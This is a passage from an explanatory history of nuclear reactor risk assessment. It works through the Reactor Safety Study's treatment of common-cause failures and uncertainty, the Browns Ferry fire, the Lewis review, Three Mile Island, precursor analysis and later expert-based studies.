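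### Counting shared causes

Rasmussen's team called common-cause failures "common mode failures" and considered them the most uncertain part of the study. The team dealt with most of them by finding the actual connection between the failures and adding it to the trees, as in the power example above.

Surry's own loss-of-power sequence shows what this could turn up. After a shutdown, the plant's auxiliary feedwater system can carry away the decay heat, and with the grid available the team expected it to fail only 4 times in 100,000. When the grid is down, some of the system's pumps depend on diesels, and the two reactors at Surry shared one of these diesels, which could serve only one of them at a time. For the other reactor, the chance of failure rose to 15 in 100,000. The team therefore calculated

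0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 6 × 10^-6 per reactor-year

where the first 0.2 is the number of grid failures a year and the second is the chance that the grid does not come back within about an hour. Using the lower failure rate, as though the grid and the feedwater system were unconnected, would have given about a quarter of that. The *Reactor Safety Study* notes that the AEC by then discouraged shared diesels of this kind.

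Sometimes the team suspected a connection but could not say how strong it was. It could then calculate the result for full independence and for full dependence, and take a figure in between. Its earthquake estimate shows the procedure. For an earthquake at the limit of what a plant was designed to survive, it put the chance of disabling any one safety system at 1 in 1,000. A core melt would usually require two systems to fail, which would happen one time in a million if the failures were independent and one time in 1,000 if they always came together. The team took the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two:

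√(10^-6 × 10^-3) = 3 × 10^-5

The study calls this the "log normal mean" and gives it an uncertainty of a factor of 30 either way, which covers the range between the two extremes.

For the illustrative diesels, the extremes are 0.0009 and 0.03. Their geometric mean is 0.0052, which gives a core damage rate of about 1.0 × 10^-4. That is somewhat higher than the estimate with a tenth of failures shared. Assuming that about 15 percent of each diesel's failures are shared would give the same rate.

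The 15 percent comes from the procedure, however, not from anything about diesels. For two machines that each fail one time in 1,000, the same procedure implies that only 3 percent of failures are shared. It assumes that more reliable machines share a smaller fraction of their failures, which may well be wrong. The weakness is clearer if the plant buys a third diesel of the same kind and any shared cause disables all three.

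| Assumption | Core damage per million reactor-years, two diesels | Three diesels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18 | 0.54 |
| A tenth of failures shared | 75 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 104 | 18 |
| Fully dependent | 600 | 600 |

The third diesel cuts the rate by a factor of 33 if failures are independent, but by only a fifth if one failure in ten is shared. The geometric mean gives nearly a sixfold reduction, without any evidence that the third diesel would still work after something disabled the first two. A backup of another type would reduce the rate much more. If a gas turbine that shared no parts or fuel with the diesels also failed 3 percent of the time, adding it would reduce the 75 to about 2.

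The choice mattered little in the earthquake estimate. The study estimated about 10^-7 core melts per reactor-year from earthquakes, and assuming full dependence would have raised its figure for plants on firm ground only to about 3 × 10^-7. Both figures are tiny compared with the total from other causes. Using the midpoint is much riskier when the shared cause accounts for most of the result, as it does with the diesels.

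Later analysts have tried to measure the shared fraction instead. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, describes one of the most widely adopted methods, which uses the ratio of independent to common-cause failures in past records and is supported by an NRC database. The alpha factors count events, and a joint failure is one event. Suppose a pair of diesels has 20 failures, of which 18 happened singly and two happened together. One of the 19 events, about 5 percent, was then a double failure, while two of the 20 failures, or a tenth, were shared.

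Counting double failures is better than taking a midpoint, but they are rare. With the illustrative figures, a shared failure would occur about once in 333 attempts to start both diesels, so 1,000 attempts would produce only about three. Analysts have to pool records from many plants, and the plants that had failures have usually fixed the causes since.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The team described its uncertainty about each failure rate with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale. This suits a quantity known "to within a factor of ten", because the true value is as likely to be ten times higher than the estimate as ten times lower. In a Monte Carlo calculation, a computer randomly picked a failure rate for each part from its distribution, calculated the probability that the system would fail, and repeated this many times. The spread of the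 results gave the uncertainty range for the system's failure probability.

When independent quantities multiply, their errors partly cancel. If each has an error factor F, meaning that its 90 percent range runs from the median divided by F to the median times F, then the error factor of a product of three is

exp √((ln F₁)² + (ln F₂)² + (ln F₃)²)

Suppose the frequency of grid failures, the chance of a shared diesel failure and the chance of not restoring power are each uncertain by a factor of 3. Their product is then uncertain by a factor of 6.7, whereas it would be 27 if all three errors always pointed the same way. An analyst who is too optimistic about one part may well be too optimistic about the others, but the formula ignores this. It also covers only the quantities in the tree, so an accident path missing from the tree does not widen the range.

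### From a melted core to casualties

The trees produced roughly 1,000 core-melt sequences. For Surry, the team grouped them into 38 physically distinct cases and used a computer program to calculate how much radioactivity would escape in each. It then sorted the results into nine release categories, two of which involved no melting.

In one of the worst categories, molten fuel falls into water at the bottom of the reactor vessel and causes a steam explosion that breaks the containment. In the mildest category that involves a core melt, the fuel melts through the concrete floor and the soil traps most of the radioactivity. Most of Surry's calculated core melts ended this way. Peach Bottom's containment is much smaller, so gases from a melting core would probably burst it before the fuel got through the floor.

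The team then combined the releases with weather records from six typical sites and census data for 68 reactor sites, about 140,000 combinations in all, and allowed for evacuation. For each combination it multiplied three probabilities:

P(release) × P(weather) × P(people downwind)

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the events are independent. The *Reactor Safety Study* admits that a violent storm might cause an accident, but argues that the same storm would scatter the radioactivity and reduce the harm. That may be true of the dose at any one place, but a storm can also block the roads people need to evacuate.

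### One in 20,000

The study put the rate of core melts at about 1 in 20,000, or 5 × 10^-5, per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, this means a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The operating record was consistent with the figure but could not support it, since 200 reactor-years without a melt only bound the rate below 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

The executive summary puts the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five either way. For core melts, the range would be 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. According to *Science and Its Limits*, Rasmussen later allowed a factor of ten either way, which raises the upper end to 1 in 2,000, the figure Weinberg checked against the record.

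The estimate of 1 in 20,000 is a median, so the true rate was as likely to be above it as below. The expected number of accidents depends on the mean, which is higher because the high values in a log-normal distribution lie so far above the median. If Rasmussen's factor of ten marks a 90 percent range, the mean is about 2.7 times the median, or 1 in 7,500. The chance of a core melt somewhere among 100 reactors would then be about 1 in 75 a year.

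Most core melts in the calculation did little harm outside the plant. The most likely result was less than one death and less than $1 million in damage to other people's property. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that an accident with ten or more early deaths would happen once in 3 million reactor-years, so about one core melt in 150 would be that bad. An accident with a thousand or more deaths would happen once in 100 million reactor-years. The worst accident it considered would kill 3,300 people within about a year, with a probability of one in a billion.

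The executive summary compared these figures with other dangers, including the average American's yearly chance of dying from each.

| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Fires and hot substances | 1 in 25,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

The Reactor Safety Study also calculated that non-nuclear accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 reactors to kill large numbers of people. It estimated that the reactors were as likely to cause an accident that killed 1,000 people as a meteor was to kill 1,000 people in an American population centre.

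These comparisons count only deaths soon after the accident. The team explained in a footnote that it had no comparable figures for the delayed effects of other disasters. Omitting delayed effects hardly matters for most hazards, but for reactors it leaves out most of the toll. *Science and Its Limits* reports that, for the worst accident, the study predicted 1,500 delayed cancers a year among 10 million exposed people. Over 30 years that would make 45,000, nearly 14 times the number of early deaths. The study published the delayed cancers elsewhere in the summary, where it compared them with the much larger number of cancers the same people would get anyway.

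The comparisons also set a motor-vehicle figure based on counted deaths beside a reactor figure calculated by multiplying estimates. The gap between the two is so wide that a tenfold error in the core-melt rate would not close it, though a missing accident path or a much deadlier release might.

The team left it to a broader part of society to judge whether the risk was acceptable. It excluded sabotage from the total because it knew of no convincing way to estimate how often people would attempt it.

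### What the trees were good for

The calculation revealed weak points that had received little attention in the argument over emergency cooling, which had been about large pipe breaks. For Surry, the study estimated that large breaks would cause about 3 core melts per million reactor-years and the smallest class of breaks about 20. Small breaks were ten times as frequent, and the high-pressure pumps needed to cope with them were not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps used after a large break.

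At Peach Bottom, most of the estimated core melt risk came from failures to shut down the reactor or to cool it afterwards, and pipe breaks of any size added very little. The plant could expect about ten shutdowns a year and had to remove the decay heat after each one. The team put the chance of failing to remove it at 1.6 in a million per shutdown, or about 16 core melts per million reactor-years. Failures to stop the chain reaction quickly enough added about 10 more, which is one failure per million shutdowns. Epler's estimate of the failure rate for automatic shutdown was a thousand times higher, and General Electric's was far lower.

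The most useful discovery concerned two valves at Surry. They stood one behind the other and kept the reactor's water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of emergency cooling pipes built for 600. If both failed, the pipes would almost certainly burst. The reactor would lose its coolant and part of its emergency cooling at once, and because the break would be outside the containment, radioactivity could escape directly into the air. Nobody could tell during operation whether one valve had already failed, so the plant might be relying on the other alone.

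The team estimated that this accident would happen about 4 times per million reactor-years. It accounted for less than a tenth of all core melts but the largest share of the worst releases. According to the *Reactor Safety Study*, testing each valve separately every month would make the accident about 20 times rarer. A regulator can act on a finding like this without believing the total of 1 in 20,000, as long as they accept that two valves in a row are a poor defence if nobody checks them.

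The method's other strength is that it uses failures common enough to count. The team reported that its estimates for whole systems closely matched experience wherever measurements existed. Engineers can keep checking such estimates against fleet records. If 100 plants with the illustrative diesels tested both machines together every month, they would run 1,200 tests a year. Both diesels would fail in about one of those tests if failures were independent, and in four or five if a tenth of each diesel's failures came from a shared cause. Engineers could tell which was true within a few years, although they would need tens of thousands of reactor-years to see the resulting core damage.

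Those tests would take place on ordinary days, with the grid working. They would show whether the diesels share bad fuel or faulty parts, but not whether a flood that brought down the grid would also reach the diesels' room.

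## From 1975: Fires, a meltdown and near misses test the calculation

On 22 March 1975, a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Rasmussen's team had circulated a draft of its report and was still working on the final version. The fire disabled safety systems together with their backups, so it tested the part of the calculation the team considered most uncertain.

### A candle in the cable room

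Many of the plant's cables ran through a room directly below the control room that two of its reactors shared. Workers had broken open a seal in the wall between this room and the reactor building to add cables. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher in the cable room, so air would blow through any gap they left. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*, the workers were using a candle flame to check a temporary seal for air leaks. The seal's polyurethane caught fire, and the fire spread along the cables into the reactor building.

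The cables carried power and control signals to both the safety systems and their backups. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems on Unit 1 and most of those on Unit 2 (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). Rules on separating cables were supposed to stop a fire in one tray from disabling so many systems, but the plant had not followed all of them.

The crew still had to remove decay heat from Unit 1, and the water in its core was boiling away. To keep the pressure low enough to add more water, they had to let steam out through relief valves. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues give the fullest account of what followed in their 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Seven of the eleven relief valves failed early in the fire, and the crew lost the other four after five and a half hours. That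 left one small pump, which normally served the control rods and could not supply enough water for long. The crew repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

The fire would have been less serious if the crew had used water on it early. The AEC had feared that water would short-circuit the backup systems, and had encouraged plants to install carbon dioxide extinguishers in electrical areas instead. The cable room did not have fire hoses or the pipes to supply them. David Notley, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first fire safety expert, thought regulators had considered nuclear power a special case and dismissed what other industries knew about fires, according to the commission's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013). After Browns Ferry, the commission wrote new fire protection rules.

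### One fire in the study

The final Reactor Safety Study came out seven months after the fire. Its main analysis had concluded that fires added a negligible amount to the risk, and they hardly appear in its account of what causes accidents. But in an appendix, the team analysed the Browns Ferry fire separately and estimated that, once it had started, the chance of a core melt was about 1 in 300.

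The appendix makes it hard to call fires negligible. If a fire like this happens once in 200 reactor-years, about the length of the American record at the time, and leads to a core melt one time in 300, the rate of core melts from such fires is

(1/200) × (1/300) = 1.7 × 10^-5 per reactor-year

which is a third of the study's total of 5 × 10^-5. A frequency based on one fire is very uncertain, and plants improved their fire protection afterwards. But nobody could have known from the main analysis that fires might matter this much.

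Lewis and his colleagues did not trust the 1 in 300 either. That estimate depended partly on how likely the last four relief valves were to fail sooner, when the core was giving off more heat. The valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they stopped after five and a half hours because the crew had used up the air. Rasmussen's team instead assumed that the valves could fail at any moment, with an average life of five and a half hours, which made the chance of an earlier failure 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent. By the same formula, a car that runs 250 miles on a full tank would have a 14 percent chance of running 500 miles on the next one.

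Lewis and colleagues therefore declined to say how near a miss Browns Ferry had been. They argued that the answer depends on which parts of the event were matters of chance, and they found few. This is a good objection to the formula, but the question still has meaning. A crew that opened the valves more often would have emptied the tank sooner, and an analyst could try to estimate how much crews differ.

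### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

The NRC had set up the review in July 1977, after Representative Morris Udall complained about the Reactor Safety Study, particularly its executive summary. Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California at Santa Barbara, chaired a group of seven that included past critics and defenders of the study.

They found the method sound. They wrote that event trees and fault trees are a way of applying logic, so it makes no sense to call them fundamentally flawed. They also saw limits to what a tree can represent. A branch usually has two outcomes, but a valve can leak instead of being open or shut, and a fire can vary in size and duration. They recommended that the NRC use the method more widely, especially for comparing accident paths and deciding what to inspect and study.

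Lewis's group was much more critical of the numbers. Rasmussen's team had given its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, and the group was certain that this was too small, mainly because of the shortage of data, the treatment of common-cause failures and some of the statistics. The group also pointed out that the team had studied two reactors and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two, Peach Bottom, had an automatic pump trip that cut one kind of core-melt risk tenfold, and many other reactors did not have it in 1975.

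The group's clearest example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core of a boiling-water reactor. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in 10^12. For an upper figure, the team supposed that whenever one rod failed, there was a 1 percent chance that all three did, which gives one time in a million. It then took the geometric mean, as it had for earthquakes:

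√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9

An ordinary average of the same two figures is 5 × 10^-7, 500 times higher. Nothing known about control rods favours one kind of average over the other. The lower figure is unrealistically low because it assumes that neighbouring rods share no causes of failure, yet including it lowers the answer by a factor of a thousand. The reviewers wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

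They preferred an estimate that the NRC's staff had made later from an actual failure. During a test at a German boiling-water reactor of American design, the shutdown system had turned out not to work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, or 1.5 × 10^-3 per reactor-year. If plants test the system monthly, a fault lasts about two weeks on average before somebody finds it, so the chance that the system is out of order when needed is

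1.5 × 10^-3 × (2/52) = 6 × 10^-5

This estimate is four to five times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. It rests on a single event, but anyone can see where it came from and revise it when another failure occurs.

### Too high or too low?

The reviewers could not tell whether the study's core-melt rate was too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated common-cause failures and might have missed some accident paths, which would make the true rate higher than its estimate. But it had used cautious assumptions taken from regulation, and had largely discounted the chance that plant crews would improvise, as the crew at Browns Ferry had. Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

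A wider range affects the expected number of accidents even if nobody knows whether the estimate is too high or too low. In a log-normal distribution with a fixed median, the mean rises as the range widens. The table keeps the study's median of 1 in 20,000 and changes only the error factor, which is assumed to mark a 90 percent range.

| Error factor either way | Mean divided by median | Mean core-melt rate per reactor-year |
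|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1 in 12,400 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 1 in 2,400 |

With an error factor of 30, the expected rate of core melts in a fleet of 100 reactors is about one every 24 years, compared with one every 124 years with a factor of 5. Anyone estimating the expected harm therefore has to account for the uncertainty as well as the best estimate.

The members of the group all accepted that no set of trees can be complete, so analysts can only hope to show that what they left out is small. Some members thought the missing paths would add at most a modest multiple to the total. They reasoned that plants had run for several hundred reactor-years, and that the calculated rate was less than a hundred times lower than the lowest rate this record could rule out. A large missing path, they thought, should by then have produced some recognisable early stages, and the only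 possible example they knew of was Browns Ferry. But Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the core-melt rate was far below the upper limit set by experience.

The Browns Ferry fire should count as more than a possible exception, because it was the most serious accident at an American commercial light-water reactor up to that time.

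The industry thought the study had instead overestimated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report for the utilities' research institute, concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. But it also concluded that the study's error bars were 13 times too small, which agreed with the finding Lewis's group was surest of.

### The NRC's partial withdrawal

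In 1975 the NRC publicly praised the study as a realistic assessment and repeated its comparisons with everyday risks. On 18 January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk. It also accepted that the peer review had been inadequate.

In the same statement, the NRC still supported wider use of risk assessment in its decisions, wherever the data were good enough. It told staff they could use the study's estimates to compare designs or rank accident paths, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would now receive the Lewis report with it.

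This division makes sense because an error that affects two estimates equally cancels out in their ratio. If an analyst's pump failure rates are all three times too low, two designs that depend on the same pumps will still rank in the right order. But the ranking can be wrong if the error affects only one design. For example, an analyst who overlooks shared causes of failure will overrate a third identical diesel generator relative to a backup of another type.

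### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, letting coolant escape for more than two hours. The instruments led the operators to believe that the system was too full of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

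According to *Science and Its Limits*, the world's light-water reactors had by then run for about 700 reactor-years. The chance of at least one core melt in that time is 1 − e^(−700r), where r is the rate of core melts per reactor-year.

| Assumed core-melt rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 700 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (the study's median) | 3.4% |
| 1 in 7,500 (the mean, with an error factor of 10) | 8.9% |
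| 1 in 2,000 (Rasmussen's upper limit) | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

At the median rate, the chance of an accident this early was 3 percent, which made it surprising but possible. At Rasmussen's upper limit, it was hardly surprising. If the industry's report had been right that the mean was 12 times too high, the chance would have been well under 1 percent.

A fairer way to use the accident is to compare how likely it was at different core melt rates. If r is the rate per reactor-year, the chance of exactly one melt in 700 reactor-years is 700r × e^(−700r), which is 3.4 percent at 1 in 20,000 and 25 percent at 1 in 2,000. The accident was therefore about seven times as likely at the higher rate. Someone who had thought the lower rate ten times as likely to be correct would still lean slightly towards it after the accident, while someone who had thought the two equally likely would strongly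 prefer the higher.

The next 1,500 reactor-years passed without a core melt, which weakens this evidence. One melt in 2,200 reactor-years favours the higher rate by less than four to one, so a single accident is too little to settle a dispute over a factor of ten. It is much stronger evidence against very low figures. If a designer had claimed a rate of 10^-7 per reactor-year for all these reactors, the chance of a melt within 700 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 14,000, and almost anyone would have concluded the claim was wrong.

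Rasmussen argued in defence that Three Mile Island differed from the plants his team had modelled. Surry was a Westinghouse design, while the Three Mile Island reactor was built by Babcock & Wilcox, and its steam generators held much less water and boiled dry within minutes after the supply stopped. This is a reasonable defence of the figure for Surry, but Rasmussen's team had applied its figures to the whole American fleet, including Three Mile Island. If design differences explain most of the discrepancy, the estimate for the fleet was unreliable, as Lewis's group had warned.

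The study's ranking of accident types held up better than its total. Lewis and his colleagues had complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect how much small leaks, transients and human error added to the risk. Six months later, a transient at Three Mile Island turned into a small leak, and the operators' mistakes made it a core melt. Robert Bernero of the NRC said in 1983 that people had focused so much on using risk analysis to meet safety goals that they neglected its use in managing risk, which "had anticipated a TMI-type event". Lochbaum (2000) quotes him in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which advocates stricter nuclear safety.

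### Turning near misses into a rate

A milder form of the accident had also happened earlier, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators cut back the emergency cooling there too. But the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and an operator closed a second valve after about twenty minutes.

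An event like this is called a precursor because it completes part of a path to an accident. Plants with several layers of defence should produce many precursors. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a one in 100 chance, it will happen about once in a million demands. In those million demands, the first failure will happen about 10,000 times, and the first two together about 100 times. Engineers can therefore learn a great deal from partial failures before any accident occurs.

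In precursor analysis, the analyst collects real events and uses event trees to calculate the chance that each would have gone on to core damage. If these chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the plants ran for T reactor-years, the estimated rate is

rate = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)/T

A real core melt counts as 1. An event with a 1 percent chance of becoming a core melt counts as 0.01, so a hundred such events count as much as one core melt.

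The plant in the earlier example has two diesel generators. Each fails 3 percent of the time, and both fail together 0.37 percent of the time. Suppose 100 such plants run for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years, and lose grid power 100 times. If nobody restores power in time after 20 percent of double failures, each loss of grid power has a 0.0037 × 0.2 ≈ 0.00075 chance of leading to core damage. Adding these chances over the 100 losses gives 0.075, and dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives an estimated rate of 7.5 × 10^-5 per reactor-year. This is the correct rate for this plant, and the analyst has found it without waiting for a core melt, which would take about 13,000 reactor-years on average.

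An analyst can easily get a different answer from the same record. Suppose that in five of the 100 events one diesel failed and the other started. The analyst would naturally treat those five as more dangerous. Once one diesel has failed, the other fails about 12 percent of the time, so the chance of core damage is about 0.025.

| What happened | Events | Chance of core damage for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
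| Grid lost, both diesels started | 95 | 0.00075 | 0.07 |
| Grid lost, one diesel failed | 5 | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| All events | 100 | | 0.20 |

The estimate is now 2 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, more than two and a half times the correct rate. The analyst has taken the diesel failures as given, but where the diesels worked, has still counted the chance that they might have failed. The figure of 0.00075 already allows for the cases in which a diesel fails, so raising the figure for those cases without lowering it for the others counts part of the danger twice. To get an unbiased total, the analyst has to take what happened as given only up to the same point in every event, such as the loss of the grid. The higher figure of 0.025 is still the one to use for deciding which events most need attention.

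Precursors also help with the completeness problem, because an event can reveal a path that nobody had drawn, as Browns Ferry did for cable fires. But the probability of the rest of each path still has to be calculated. In the example, the number of grid failures is observed, while the chance that someone restores power in time comes from the model. If the analyst assumes crews succeed 98 percent of the time instead of 80, the estimated rate falls by a factor of ten, and the record of 100 grid failures cannot show which figure is right.

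### The Oak Ridge study and Davis-Besse

Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the first large study of this kind for the NRC in June 1982, covering American plants from 1969 to 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, analysts screened 19,400 reports that plants had filed and picked 529 for detailed review. They identified 169 precursors and judged 52 significant. Three Mile Island ranked first, with a core damage probability of 100 percent, and the Browns Ferry fire ranked second.

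The study estimated the rate of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the median in the Reactor Safety Study. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, founded by the industry after Three Mile Island, reviewed the same events and estimated a much lower rate. Precursor analysts can disagree this much because each probability depends on which backup equipment they count and how likely they think the crew was to recover. They can also disagree about whether to keep counting an event after plants have fixed its cause. That choice matters most for Three Mile Island, which counts as 1 in the total, while most other events count as small fractions. Leaving it out is defensible in a forecast for the repaired plants, but an estimate of how safe the plants were in the 1970s has to include it.

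Davis-Besse had another precursor in 2002. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked fitting in the lid of the reactor vessel and eaten a football-sized hole through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the coolant. The NRC had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to postpone it until a shutdown in February. Workers found the hole during that inspection, in March.

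No pipe had broken and no safety system had been needed, so the NRC could not start its analysis from an actual event. It had to estimate how likely the lining had been to burst during the preceding year, and whether emergency cooling would then have worked. It put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. To estimate the chance of a burst, it had to judge how long a thin sheet of steel that was never meant to bear the load would last.

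The case also shows how a low risk estimate can discourage people from looking for errors in it. Risk assessments usually treated the vessel as practically unbreakable, which Lochbaum had objected to two years before. A hole in the lid would have been less severe than a burst vessel, and the emergency systems were meant to handle such a leak. But the plant had run for years while boric acid collected on the lid.

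The NRC still analyses precursors every year. It counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and calls it significant if the chance was at least one in 1,000. Its annual reports into the early 2020s listed no significant precursor after Davis-Besse. This record is more informative than the absence of core melts, because significant precursors should be far more common than accidents. But the record still depends on analysts recognising dangerous conditions, and at Davis-Besse nobody did until the steel was nearly gone.

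### NUREG-1150 and the use of experts

The NRC replaced the Reactor Safety Study in 1990 with a new assessment, NUREG-1150. It covered Surry and Peach Bottom again and added Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Zion in Illinois. It also gave much more attention to what happens after the core melts, such as whether hydrogen explodes or molten fuel breaches the containment. Data on these questions were scarce, and researchers could not run a meltdown test on a full-sized reactor to get more.

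The analysts therefore questioned panels of experts using a set procedure. They trained the experts to express beliefs as probabilities, presented the evidence on each question, and let them discuss it. Each expert then separately gave a probability distribution and the reasons for it, and the analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights.

The choice of average again makes a large difference. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the containment will fail early, and another thinks it is 50 percent. The equal-weight average is 25.5 percent, while the geometric mean, which Rasmussen's team would have used for two bounds, is 7 percent. With two experts, the equal-weight average can never fall below half the higher estimate, however low the other is. The analysts also carried the whole spread of opinion through to the final results. Lewis's group had criticised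 the Reactor Safety Study for leaving out the uncertainty about some of the ways a containment can fail.

An outside committee under Herbert Kouts reviewed NUREG-1150 for the NRC. It called the study "a good report" and commended the NRC for consulting experts beyond those who had produced it. This was an improvement on 1975, when readers often could not tell which numbers came from data and which from someone's opinion.

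Critics doubted that better procedures had made the results reliable. In a 1989 report for Greenpeace, *IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues wrote that different teams analysing common causes in the same system could get results several orders of magnitude apart. They also noticed that analysts often find faults during an assessment, which the plant then corrects before publication. The published rate therefore describes the repaired plant, and using it for plants that nobody has examined or repaired will probably underestimate their risk.

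In 1988 the NRC had asked every American plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and all of them chose to do so with a risk assessment. Lochbaum compared the results for nearly identical plants. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri shared a standard design, yet according to the assessments, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to cause core damage at Callaway. An accident at Watts Bar in Tennessee was first calculated to be 13 times more likely than at its sister plant, Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was only twice as likely. Real differences in equipment or operation may explain some of these gaps, but the factor of 13 probably came from the analysis, since most of it disappeared on recalculation.

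### When agreement is evidence

Those assessments would have looked more convincing if they had agreed from the start, but whether they would have been more accurate depends on why they agreed. Watts Bar's second figure may be closer to Sequoyah's because someone corrected a mistake or because the analysts adopted the same assumptions, and either change could have produced the same figure.

The arithmetic resembles that of the diesel generators. Suppose each expert's estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10, and an analyst averages the logarithms of n estimates. If ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors, the uncertainty factor of the average is

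10^√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Ten experts with independent errors reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts reduce it only to a factor of 5.5, and a hundred reduce it to 5.1. Adding experts who learned from the same textbooks and data helps little, just as a third diesel generator helps little if it runs on the same contaminated fuel. Adding one person from another field may reduce the uncertainty more than adding dozens from the same field.

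A fairly small group of people assessed American reactor risk, so their reports were not independent measurements. Saul Levine, the Reactor Safety Study's staff director, also belonged to the NRC group that investigated Browns Ferry and wrote *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976). Stephen Hanauer, who had met Rasmussen at the start of the study, chaired that group. Kouts had served on Lewis's panel before he reviewed NUREG-1150. This overlap doesn't show that their judgement was poor, and Lewis's panel was openly critical.

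Browns Ferry had already shown that a shared belief can be wrong. Asking more regulators whether to use water on electrical fires would only have made their agreement look stronger. Firefighters and engineers in other industries had experience that could have corrected the belief.

Experts can still be very accurate when they get regular feedback. Lewis and his colleagues gave the example of horse racing, in which the final betting odds closely match the results over many races. Bettors find out within minutes whether they were right, and those who are often wrong lose money. An engineer who estimates how often a pump fails can similarly learn from maintenance records. But someone who estimates the chance that a molten core will break a containment building may never see it happen during their career.

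## 1986–1994: Krohn and Weingart on every plant as an experiment

On 26 April 1986, the crew of the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a safety test during a planned shutdown. They wanted to know whether the slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. According to Hackaday's *The Soviet RBMK Reactor* (2021), they had disabled the emergency core cooling beforehand and then had to keep the reactor running longer than planned. During the test, the power surged out of control, and explosions tore the reactor open. The New Republic soon reported about 30 known deaths and at least 80 people gravely ill. Hohenemser and Renn estimated in *Shifting public perceptions of nuclear risk* (1988) that the fallout had reached nearly 400 million people.

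The Chernobyl crew knew they were doing an experiment when the accident happened in 1986. Interpreting the accident in *Nuclear Power as a Social Experiment* (1987), the German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Peter Weingart argued that a nuclear plant is an experiment during ordinary operation too. Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, credited that paper with the essential parts of the argument and set it out at greater length. They called the use of a technology an implicit experiment when it also tests, in society, knowledge that nobody could test in a laboratory.

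### A theory that needs accidents

Checking a risk assessment means comparing its predictions with events. The most direct check would come from accidents, which the predictions are meant to help prevent. Engineers cannot melt down dozens of full-sized reactors in a laboratory, so the check takes place in working power stations. If the assessment is wrong, people who never agreed to test it bear the consequences.

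Weinberg had called the accident rate trans-scientific because the same evidence was missing. Krohn and Weyer thought his picture of science as a separate academic republic was out of date, because scientists increasingly learn from technology in use. They saw his imaginary test of a thousand reactors as already under way, with 417. They were more concerned with who bears the risk while scientists find out than with Weinberg's question of who should decide when scientists cannot settle a question.

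Some nuclear specialists had said much the same. Krohn and Weyer quote two East Germans who wrote in 1973 that the literature contained no reliable assessment of a plant's overall risk, and that engineers could work towards one only by carefully collecting experience from existing plants over many years. Krohn and Weyer found it ironic that scientists could admit this more openly in a country that suppressed public discussion of risk.

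Engineers can test parts of the theory without an accident, however. When they finally released the coolant from the LOFT reactor in Idaho on purpose, in late 1978, Time reported that the temperature jumped to 516°C and soon settled back to 149°C. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the test meaningless because LOFT had less than 2 percent of the output of a typical plant. That goes too far, since a small test can still expose a bad layout. But engineers depend on working plants to learn how often pipes break in service, or whether an accident might unfold in a way nobody had foreseen.

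### The laboratory's licence to fail

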